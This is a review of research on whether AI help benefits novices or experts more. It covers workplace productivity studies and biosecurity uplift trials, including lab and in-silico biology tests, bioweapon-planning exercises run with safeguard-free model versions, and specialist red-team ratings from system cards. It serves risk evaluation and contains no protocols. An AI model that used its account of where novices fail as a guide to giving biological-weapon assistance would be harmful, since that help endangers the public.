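*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI-assisted performance from later unaided performance. A trainee doctor may diagnose a cancer correctly with an AI tool without getting better at diagnosis.

Cognitive load theory is a theory of how people learn, so it mainly concerns unaided performance. At work, the finished report or program is what counts, and an expert can hand a routine part of it to a model without needing to learn anything. Harm to the expert's learning may therefore not affect the finished work, but effort wasted on unneeded help still could, because it takes time from the task.

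AI can have opposite effects on work and on learning. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, students used a version of GPT that gave complete solutions to mathematics problems, then performed worse when they lost access to it. Developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI later understood it less well, particularly if they had let the AI write or debug the code.

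AI can also improve later unaided work. In two experiments at a large Chinese teaching hospital, He and colleagues had 576 medical novices learn to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first, novices had AI during training, during the diagnoses that followed, during both or during neither. Those who had it during training were more accurate afterwards with or without AI, although the improvement was larger with it. In the second, novices who had used AI for an earlier set of diagnoses did better on a later set without it. He and colleagues think the outcome depends partly on whether AI gives a complete solution or shows which features of a case lead to the answer. They also cite evidence that professional Go players made better decisions in tournaments after studying the moves of a stronger AI, so even experts can learn from AI help that contains something new to them.

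Assisted performance is usually the relevant measure for misuse, since an attacker can keep the model open throughout. Unaided performance matters if the developer closes the attacker's account partway through, or if a model can't help with some of the work.

### Help that people can refuse

Optional help from an AI model can harm experts only if they lose time finding out whether it is useful, or if they trust it when they shouldn't. If people could ignore the model without losing time or effort, and always knew when its answer was better than their own, they would use it only when it helped, and access could never make anyone worse off.

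A simple formula shows how checking can cost more time than it saves:

time with AI = time to prompt and check + chance the answer is unusable × time to do the task alone

Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes to do a task alone and 30 minutes to prompt a model and check its answer, while a novice needs 180 minutes and 60 minutes, respectively. The answer is usable 40% of the time, and both people can tell when it isn't and then do the task themselves. The expert takes 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 minutes on average, which is 10% longer than without AI. The novice takes 60 + 0.6 × 180 = 168 minutes, which is 7% shorter. AI saves time only if the chance of a usable answer is greater than the time spent prompting and checking divided by the unaided time, which is 50% for the expert and 33% for the novice. This expert should work without the model, but may not know that its answers are usable only 40% of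 the time.

Trusting an AI's wrong answers lowers the quality of work rather than its speed. An expert who would have been right alone can end up accepting a plausible mistake. A novice who would have been wrong anyway loses less by accepting the same mistake, but is also less likely to notice it.

### Where weaker workers gained most

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, comparing agents who already had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved by 30–35%, according to Alex Imas in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a review of research on AI use. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

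The developers had trained the assistant on the conversations of successful agents, so it passed on those agents' habits to weaker ones. The best agents already had these habits, which made the suggestions largely redundant for them, much like text that repeats a clear diagram. Yet in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that top workers followed the recommendations more over time, even though this slightly reduced the quality of their work. Agents also learned from the help. When software faults cut off the suggestions, they still did better than before they had AI.

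Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised experiment from early 2024 at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 customer service agents and withheld it from another 3,045. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and the agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestion. All the agents, including the best, had been in the job for less than a year.

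Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the weeks before the experiment. The table shows the effect of having access to the assistant, whether or not agents used it.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Customers who returned with the same problem within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | −6.6% | +0.812 | No significant change |
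| Second fifth | −11.0% | +0.185 | No significant change |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | +0.076 | No significant change |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Strongest fifth | −4.0% | −0.283 | +0.9 percentage points |

Customer ratings showed a reversal, with large gains for the weakest agents and a loss for the strongest. All agents identified the problem faster, and those in the middle of the range improved most. Who benefited most therefore depends on whether the measure is speed or customer satisfaction.

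The strongest agents were free to ignore the assistant and often did, using its suggestions in 18.3% of chats, compared with 39.3% for the weakest agents. Access still lowered the strongest agents' ratings. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat would have lowered a top agent's ratings by about 1.5 points and raised a weak agent's by about 2.1.

Ni and colleagues blame disrupted routines rather than trust in bad advice. The top agents used the assistant least and were more sceptical of it in a survey, and its diagnoses matched the agents' own final classification about as often for the strongest agents as for the weakest. Agents at Alibaba handle two or three chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent more time away from each customer, often starting on someone else's problem. They took 8.6% longer to reply overall and 17.4% longer at the end of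 a chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. The Shakespeare experts similarly complained that notes broke their concentration, although the agents could have ignored the suggestions.

The sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. Agents who topped the ratings partly by luck would probably have slipped back the next month with or without AI, and unlucky agents at the bottom would have recovered. Comparing agents with and without AI in the same fifth removes this problem, and Ni and colleagues describe their analysis as such a comparison. But the results for the separate fifths are hard to reconcile with the overall result. If the fourth fifth counts as zero, the five effects on ratings average about +0.16, while access raised ratings by only 0.042 in the whole sample. Differences in how many days or rated chats each fifth contributed may explain the gap. The estimate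 of extra time away from each customer is also only weakly significant.

Researchers have also found levelling with a newer model and a more varied group of people. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 in late 2025 for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Participants received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The study compared people with and without an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and people who had completed more than half of a degree with those who had not.

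Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, so the gap fell to 0.139. Education is a different aptitude from knowledge of the task, and the exercise needed no specialist knowledge, so no participant was an expert in the sense relevant to expertise reversal. The result is better evidence of how well AI replaces general reading, reasoning and writing skills.

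Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked participants to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details. People who had used AI did no worse than the others. The less educated users kept a small advantage of about 0.171 standard deviations over similar people who had worked alone, but they scored 0.200 below the more educated users. Participants who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up questions only if they had also worked hard on the task. This fits McNamara's view that people learn by doing some of the thinking themselves.

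### Where AI widened the gap or slowed experts down

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Cruces and colleagues report that it had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, because entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. This is the opposite of expertise reversal. Many steps come between a business decision and its effect on profit, so running a business is more like the long tasks on which experts may gain most than like a short writing exercise.

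Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks the model could do well, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work, according to Cruces and colleagues. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by about 43%, and those above average by 17%. But on a task beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, interpret this as amplification, in which able consultants used AI well and weaker ones relied on it too much. The lower overall success rate does not establish this, because able consultants could also have caused it by giving up correct answers.

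Software studies have also produced conflicting results. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. But Cruces and colleagues note that data on more than 160,000 developers showed gains concentrated among the experienced ones. The larger study was not a randomised experiment, so experienced developers might also differ in which tools they adopted or what they worked on.

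The best-known evidence of harm to experts comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

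Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

The checking formula describes much of what happened. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time. The slowdown was also larger on tasks they knew well, as the expertise reversal effect would predict, though Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks. In the labelled recordings, developers used AI on about five in six of the tasks where it was allowed. Being free to refuse AI help did not protect developers who overestimated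 it. But some said AI made the work less effortful, so a few may have accepted working more slowly in exchange for comfort.

Highly skilled people lost time with the tools of early 2025 in this trial. The trial can't show that novices gain more, because it included none.

That slowdown appears to have ended. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR started in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero effect, but both estimates probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held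 back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers decline.

Newer models have produced further gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone in the pilot used AI, METR did not have to recruit developers willing to work without it.

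METR also examined AI's contribution to research inside Anthropic, where the staff are highly skilled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on which benchmarks METR used and how. This measures the output of a whole company, so it does not show how much any one expert gained, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that AI slows experts down.

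Checking still takes time, though sometimes a colleague has to do it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed software work at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made people more productive at coding, but their code took longer to review and a larger share of it needed revision. A trial that measured only the coding productivity of the person using the agent would show a gain but miss some of this extra work.

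### When the user has to judge the answer

In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) propose that "judgement burden" explains why AI narrows gaps in some studies and widens them in others. This burden is the expertise and effort a person needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output. It depends on how much the output varies in quality and on who has to check it.

When AI's output is reliably good, or a competent person has already checked it, weaker users gain knowledge they lacked, while stronger users get mostly what they already know. When the quality varies and users must check it themselves, stronger users can pick out the good parts, while weaker users act on the errors or discard everything. Dang and Nguyen place customer support, professional writing and the consultants' easier tasks, where AI narrowed gaps, in the first category, and the Kenyan entrepreneurs and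 the consultants' harder task in the second. Otis and colleagues found that strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

The study of consultants provides the best support, because people from one firm used the same kind of AI on tasks within and beyond its ability. But Dang and Nguyen already knew the results of the studies they sorted, so the fit is not an independent test.

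Their own study is not a clean test either. In one half of a first-year economics course, students received AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides that a tutor had checked. The other half of the course and the previous year's course had nothing similar. Across 170 students in the two years, access to the materials was associated with an extra 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the weakest fifth. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that the study can't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of extra revision aids, because no group received unchecked AI materials. Students may also have moved their revision time towards the half of the course with new materials. They took the exam unaided, so the study concerns learning and not assisted work.

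Other research supports parts of the explanation. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, followed 15 researchers who worked across two fields. The participants examined AI output more critically in their main field and found it hardest to verify in their second field, where they most needed help.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, designed a task that invited an error to see who would notice it. They gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. The agent's default solution constructed it from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so its accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained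 this flaw.

People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the output, so they completed less of the task. Novices might therefore appear to benefit more from the agent if work is judged by completeness, and experts if it is judged by validity. Ma and colleagues did not test anyone without AI on the main task, so they could not calculate gains. They treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

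The ability to judge AI output may be different from knowledge of the subject. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students study how language models work and randomly assigned them to use either ChatGPT alone or any resources except language models. Neither students' grades nor their prior knowledge predicted how much ChatGPT helped. The best predictor was skill at prompting the model and at filtering and verifying its answers, and students with little of this skill gained little or did worse. The students rated their own skill before the experiment, which is a weak way to measure it. If the result holds up, a computer-literate novice could gain more than an expert who has rarely used AI, and a trial that recorded only subject knowledge would not show why.

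METR's 2025 trial and the Alibaba experiment fit the explanation less well. The developers in METR's trial had unreliable help and plenty of expertise to judge it, yet they lost time. They rejected more than half of the suggestions, so they did not simply accept bad code. Expertise helps people judge AI output, but that is little use if checking takes almost as long as doing the work. At Alibaba, the assistant's diagnoses were about as consistent for strong agents as for weak ones, but the strong agents still lost quality because their work became more fragmented.

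The AI's reliability is therefore a better predictor of when weaker people gain than of when experts lose. Models have improved, so AI may now narrow the gap between weaker and stronger people even on a task like the one where it misled consultants a few years ago.

### A floor under everyone

If the output is reliable, the simplest prediction is that AI puts a floor under performance. Anyone who would do worse than the model uses its answer, and anyone who would do better keeps their own:

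score with AI = the higher of the person's own score and the model's score

In the earlier example, the novice scored 32 without AI and the expert 68. If the model alone scores 60, the novice gains 28 points and the expert gains nothing. If a better model scores 80, the novice gains 48 and the expert 12, and the gap disappears. Under this rule, AI can narrow the gap between two people or leave it unchanged, but it can't widen the gap or lower anyone's score.

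Chen and Meng also use the word "floor", but in their main equation they assume that a model gives everyone a draft of the same value, to which people add their own skill. AI therefore raises everyone's score by the same number of points. Chen and Meng also consider a version in which AI both adds to a person's skill and multiplies it. The table applies these rules to the same two people and adds the case of someone who always accepts the model's answer.

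| How the AI helps | Novice without → with AI | Expert without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the better answer; model scores 60 | 32 → 60 (+28) | 68 → 68 (0) |
| Add 20 points to everyone | 32 → 52 (+20) | 68 → 88 (+20) |
| Multiply own score by 1.25, then add 10 | 32 → 50 (+18) | 68 → 95 (+27) |
| Always accept the model's answer of 60 | 32 → 60 (+28) | 68 → 60 (−8) |

A constant addition leaves the gap in points unchanged but narrows the proportional gap, because 20 points is 63% of the novice's original score and 29% of the expert's. Chen and Meng say their equation matches the customer support study, in which the weakest agents gained about 35% and the strongest gained almost nothing. The match is poor unless the strongest agents were already many times as productive as the weakest. If they resolved twice as many issues per hour, a constant addition would have raised their output by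 about 17%. The rule of keeping the better answer fits the study's result better, and the small loss of quality among the best agents suggests that they sometimes accepted an answer worse than their own.

The floor model fails when people can't tell which answer is better. In the harder consulting task, some people would have done better to keep their own answers, so the last row of the table describes them more accurately than the first. Weaker people can also fall short of the floor, as in trials where novices with AI do worse than the AI alone. Someone who doesn't know what to ask, or doesn't understand the answer, won't get the full benefit of the AI.

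Skilled people who correct a model's draft can score higher than either they or the model would alone. Chen and Meng expect this on analytical tasks such as difficult medical diagnosis and complex legal strategy, where AI multiplies what an experienced person can do. Cruces and colleagues found that better-educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant more effectively, which may be why they kept a small lead.

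The model also leaves out time. An expert who checks a draft and then discards it, as the developers in METR's first trial often did, gets the same score but finishes later. The floor covers only the parts of a project that AI can do well, so a novice still has to complete the others alone.

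## What biology trials show about novices and experts

Researchers have tested AI help with biology on people ranging from undergraduates with little laboratory experience to specialists with doctorates. Most trials recruited people at only one level of skill, so they show whether that group gained but not whether another group would have gained more. The main exception is an OpenAI study published in January 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now.

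### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no protocols, and could try each task as often as they liked. Those with AI could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

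The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks, which together stand in for constructing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the estimate is so imprecise that AI could have cut the chance of completing the workflow by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had not expected this floor effect, since they had planned the trial around success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it.

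More people succeeded at the individual tasks, for which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

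None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest, and people with AI also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large gain for novices using mid-2025 models, and weak evidence for a modest gain.

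Hong and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of AI depended on biology experience, using only the cell-growing task because too few people succeeded at the later ones. They found no significant difference (P = 0.27). But everyone in the trial was a novice, so the test compared people with very little experience to people with slightly more. It was also imprecise. If the participants are split into a more and a less experienced half, the standard error of the difference between the halves' gains is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the average gain of 13.5 points on that task. The trial could have missed a 20-point larger gain in the more experienced half.

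Hong and colleagues found that people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were people who used the models more. This weakens the criticism that many participants used AI badly because they never uploaded an image, but doesn't refute it, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to rate it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

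The results of a much smaller laboratory trial favoured AI more. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees a routine three-day task that ended with bacteria producing a protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 26% of the time.

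After a second attempt, the paper reports totals of four out of five with AI and three out of five without, but it also says that only one more person in the internet group succeeded the second time, which would make that group's total two. Staff gave hints to anyone who got stuck, so the rates overstate what the participants could have done alone. Some of the complete beginners using AI complained that its answers were too detailed and slowed them down, a complaint cognitive load theorists would expect from experts.

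### What forecasters expected

Active Site's result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table gives the median forecast of how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

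| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But their forecasts implied the smallest proportional gain from AI, about a third, while the superforecasters' implied a doubling. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but the result is a reason for caution about expert panels' judgments of how much a model would help novices.

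After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The forecasters assumed that slightly better models would make little difference in the laboratory, but later work on the trial's transcripts gives some reason to doubt this.

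### How wrong advice affected the laboratory result

The November 2026 reanalysis of the Active Site trial, by Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, suggests that many novices failed at DNA assembly because they chose an approach that could not have worked. Only 29 of the people with AI, not 56, had chosen a workable approach, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Many readers had taken the trial as evidence that novices fail because they lack practical skill, which a chatbot cannot supply.

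The success rate at the bench therefore depends on who is counted. It is 16% of all 77 people with AI, 21% of the 56 whom the original analysis counted as having chosen correctly, and 41% of the 29 who had a workable approach. As a rough calculation, if all 60 people who started the task had received correct advice and succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. If nothing else changed, and if success at one task were unrelated to success at another, doubling the success rate on this task would also double the share of people completing all three, from about 5% to 10%.

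The 41% figure is probably too high for the others, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as an upper estimate. People who picked the right approach were perhaps more careful or better informed, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also analysed only the AI group. Hong and colleagues had found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, so people relying on web pages may have made about as many mistakes. The reanalysis shows that bad advice reduced novices' success, but not that they would have done better without the AI.

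Much of the failure happened before anyone began lab work, which supports the argument that experts gain most because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues also think novices may have lacked the knowledge to recognise an incorrect answer or ask the right follow-up question. But newer models give fewer wrong answers, which reduces the experts' advantage. In April 2026, SecureBio found that pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answering alone, scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge.

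Knowing biology may also help people write requests to AI less than the argument assumes. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) had AI agents based on seven models operate specialised software for biological design. They wrote several versions of each request, adding biological detail to imitate users with more knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks, but on one of them many models seemed to do worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that even a knowledgeable user may find it hard to predict which information an agent needs. However, they used prewritten requests rather than human participants, and a real expert could have reacted when an agent went wrong.

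If asking an AI for help gets easier and checking its answers matters less, the main advantage left to experts is their judgment at the bench. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. Active Site's participants had eight weeks, which was long enough to learn manual techniques but not to learn to diagnose undocumented failures.

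### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when the whole task was on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* studied two groups. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience usually did one coding task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

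As described earlier, AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology exercise in which everyone received the most important published paper. People with only the internet scored 58% and people with AI 53%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers think the paper removed most of AI's advantage because participants no longer had to find the relevant literature, though the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. A novice who already has the right document may need much less help from AI.

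The overall gain is too large to be due to chance, but it is less certain how well it applies to other novices. Ten people supplied all the answers to the written questions. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so the participants were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

The researchers also compared novices with experts, who worked without AI, on four sets of questions. Novices with AI did better on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices could take much longer,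 which may explain part of the novices' lead.

These numbers don't include experts using AI, so we can't tell whether novices or experts gained more. On the virology test, novices gained 22.6 points, and experts would have to reach 44.8% to gain as much. This seems quite possible, because the leading model scored 43.8% on its own. An expert who copied its answers would gain almost as much as the novices did, and one who could correct a few of them would gain more.

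### Novices compared with the model alone

Novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% alone, almost twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. This contradicts the floor model, in which people keep whichever answer is better.

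There are two obvious explanations. Novices may have asked badly, or chosen a weaker model, and so received worse answers than the researchers did when they tested the models directly. They may also have received good answers and rejected them. A rough calculation shows how common this second mistake would have to be if it were the only one. Suppose that novices received answers to the virology test that were right 43.8% of the time, that they kept a share a of the right answers, and that they replaced wrong answers with right ones only as often as they were right without AI, which was 5.1% of the time. Their score would be:

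score with AI = 0.438 · a + 0.562 × 0.051

This equals the observed 27.7% when a is about 0.57, which means novices would have had to discard more than two in five of the right answers. That is almost certainly too many, so bad questions and weaker models must account for part of the shortfall.

The researchers have evidence that rejecting good answers was part of the problem. About 83% of the people with AI tried to verify its output, and those who deferred to it more tended to score higher. Novices at the bench did worse because they acted on wrong advice, while some at the computer did worse because they doubted correct advice. Both mistakes happen when people can't tell good answers from bad ones. Telling people to check more, or to trust more, would help with only one of them. Novices with AI were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were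 completely certain.

On a few tasks, novices with AI did better than the AI alone. They scored 27.8% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, the researchers stopped collecting data on these questions early because a few participants had found some of them posted in full online.

Anthropic had previously tested novices on planning rather than knowledge. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans, and the people with Claude did noticeably better. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

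### Early studies of trained biologists

OpenAI's January 2024 study is the closest biology has come to directly comparing how much novices and experts gain from AI. Fifty participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, some people had only the internet and others also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of 10.

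| Measure (out of 10) | Gain for biologists with doctorates | Gain for students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

Experts gained 2 to 3.5 times as much as students, which is the amplifying pattern. But none of the gains was statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups' gains is even harder to establish. Assuming the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 0.63-point difference in accuracy gains would have a standard error of about 0.8. A difference that large would then be common even if both groups gained the same amount.

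In the same year, RAND published a study in which 36 people with different levels of expertise planned hypothetical biological attacks in small teams, some with one of two AI models and some with only the internet. The plans were about equally viable with and without AI. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. The public models they used often refused to help. In 2025 the biologist Kevin Esvelt reported a small trial in which people with graduate training in biology predicted the consequences of a hazard that was new to them. Those with AI did slightly worse, partly because the models misled them with invented claims, though this difference could also easily be due to chance.

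All three studies used models that are now well out of date, so they are useful mainly for their design. Esvelt's trial also shows that someone with a biology degree may still be unable to check a model's claims about an unfamiliar area of biology.

### Trials with doctoral-level biologists

Recent trials with more highly trained people come mostly from Anthropic, which reports them in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. None had expertise in biological weapons or defence. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

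| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical errors (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

On the overall marking scheme, biologists with Mythos Preview earned about 64% of the marks, while the six with only the internet earned about 37%, a significant difference. This is the clearest evidence that highly trained people gain from AI on a biology task, although it concerns a written procedure and the control group was tiny. Nobody produced a procedure that would have worked. Anthropic had decided that a mean of fewer than 1.8 critical errors would be notable, and the actual mean was more than twice that.

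The model alone did about as well as doctoral biologists using it, and its five procedures ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human ones. Novices often scored below the model, so the biologists did better relative to it, but they added nothing that the graders could see. They probably lacked the relevant expertise. Anthropic chose a task that calls for highly specialised virology, and a biologist who has never worked on such a virus has general scientific judgment but little knowledge of the procedure.

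The same card reports how more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, rated the model after trying to get dangerous help from it. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.

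Several of these specialists independently remarked that the model "helps most where the user knows least". This appears to support the view that novices gain most, but one of them warned that people may just be worse at noticing errors outside their own field, as the researchers in Hayati and colleagues' study also found. A model that is equally unreliable everywhere would then seem most helpful in the subjects its user understands least. Opinions about how much a model helped can't settle this, so each specialist would need to do graded tasks inside and outside their field, with and without the model.

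### Generalists against specialists

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later and stronger model, reports mixed results. In its chemistry tests, Anthropic found that the model was more capable when used by people with more scientific expertise and more skill at getting results from it. Chemical weapons specialists rated its help at or near specialist level, while chemists with doctorates but no weapons background, whom the card calls non-experts, rated it as moderate. The seven non-experts who had the model did significantly better than the three who had only the internet. However, the specialists and non-experts did different exercises, and the specialists may have rated the model higher partly because they chose harder questions or knew better which answers were valuable.

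In biology, the evidence suggests that less specialised people gain more from AI. Anthropic gave six teams a language model and 16 hours to design a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team had one biologist with a doctorate and one person skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts judged that two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than all three specialist teams. They also estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic sees this as a sign that access to the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, and calls the trial its strongest evidence that the model may be approaching the threshold for replacing scarce specialists.

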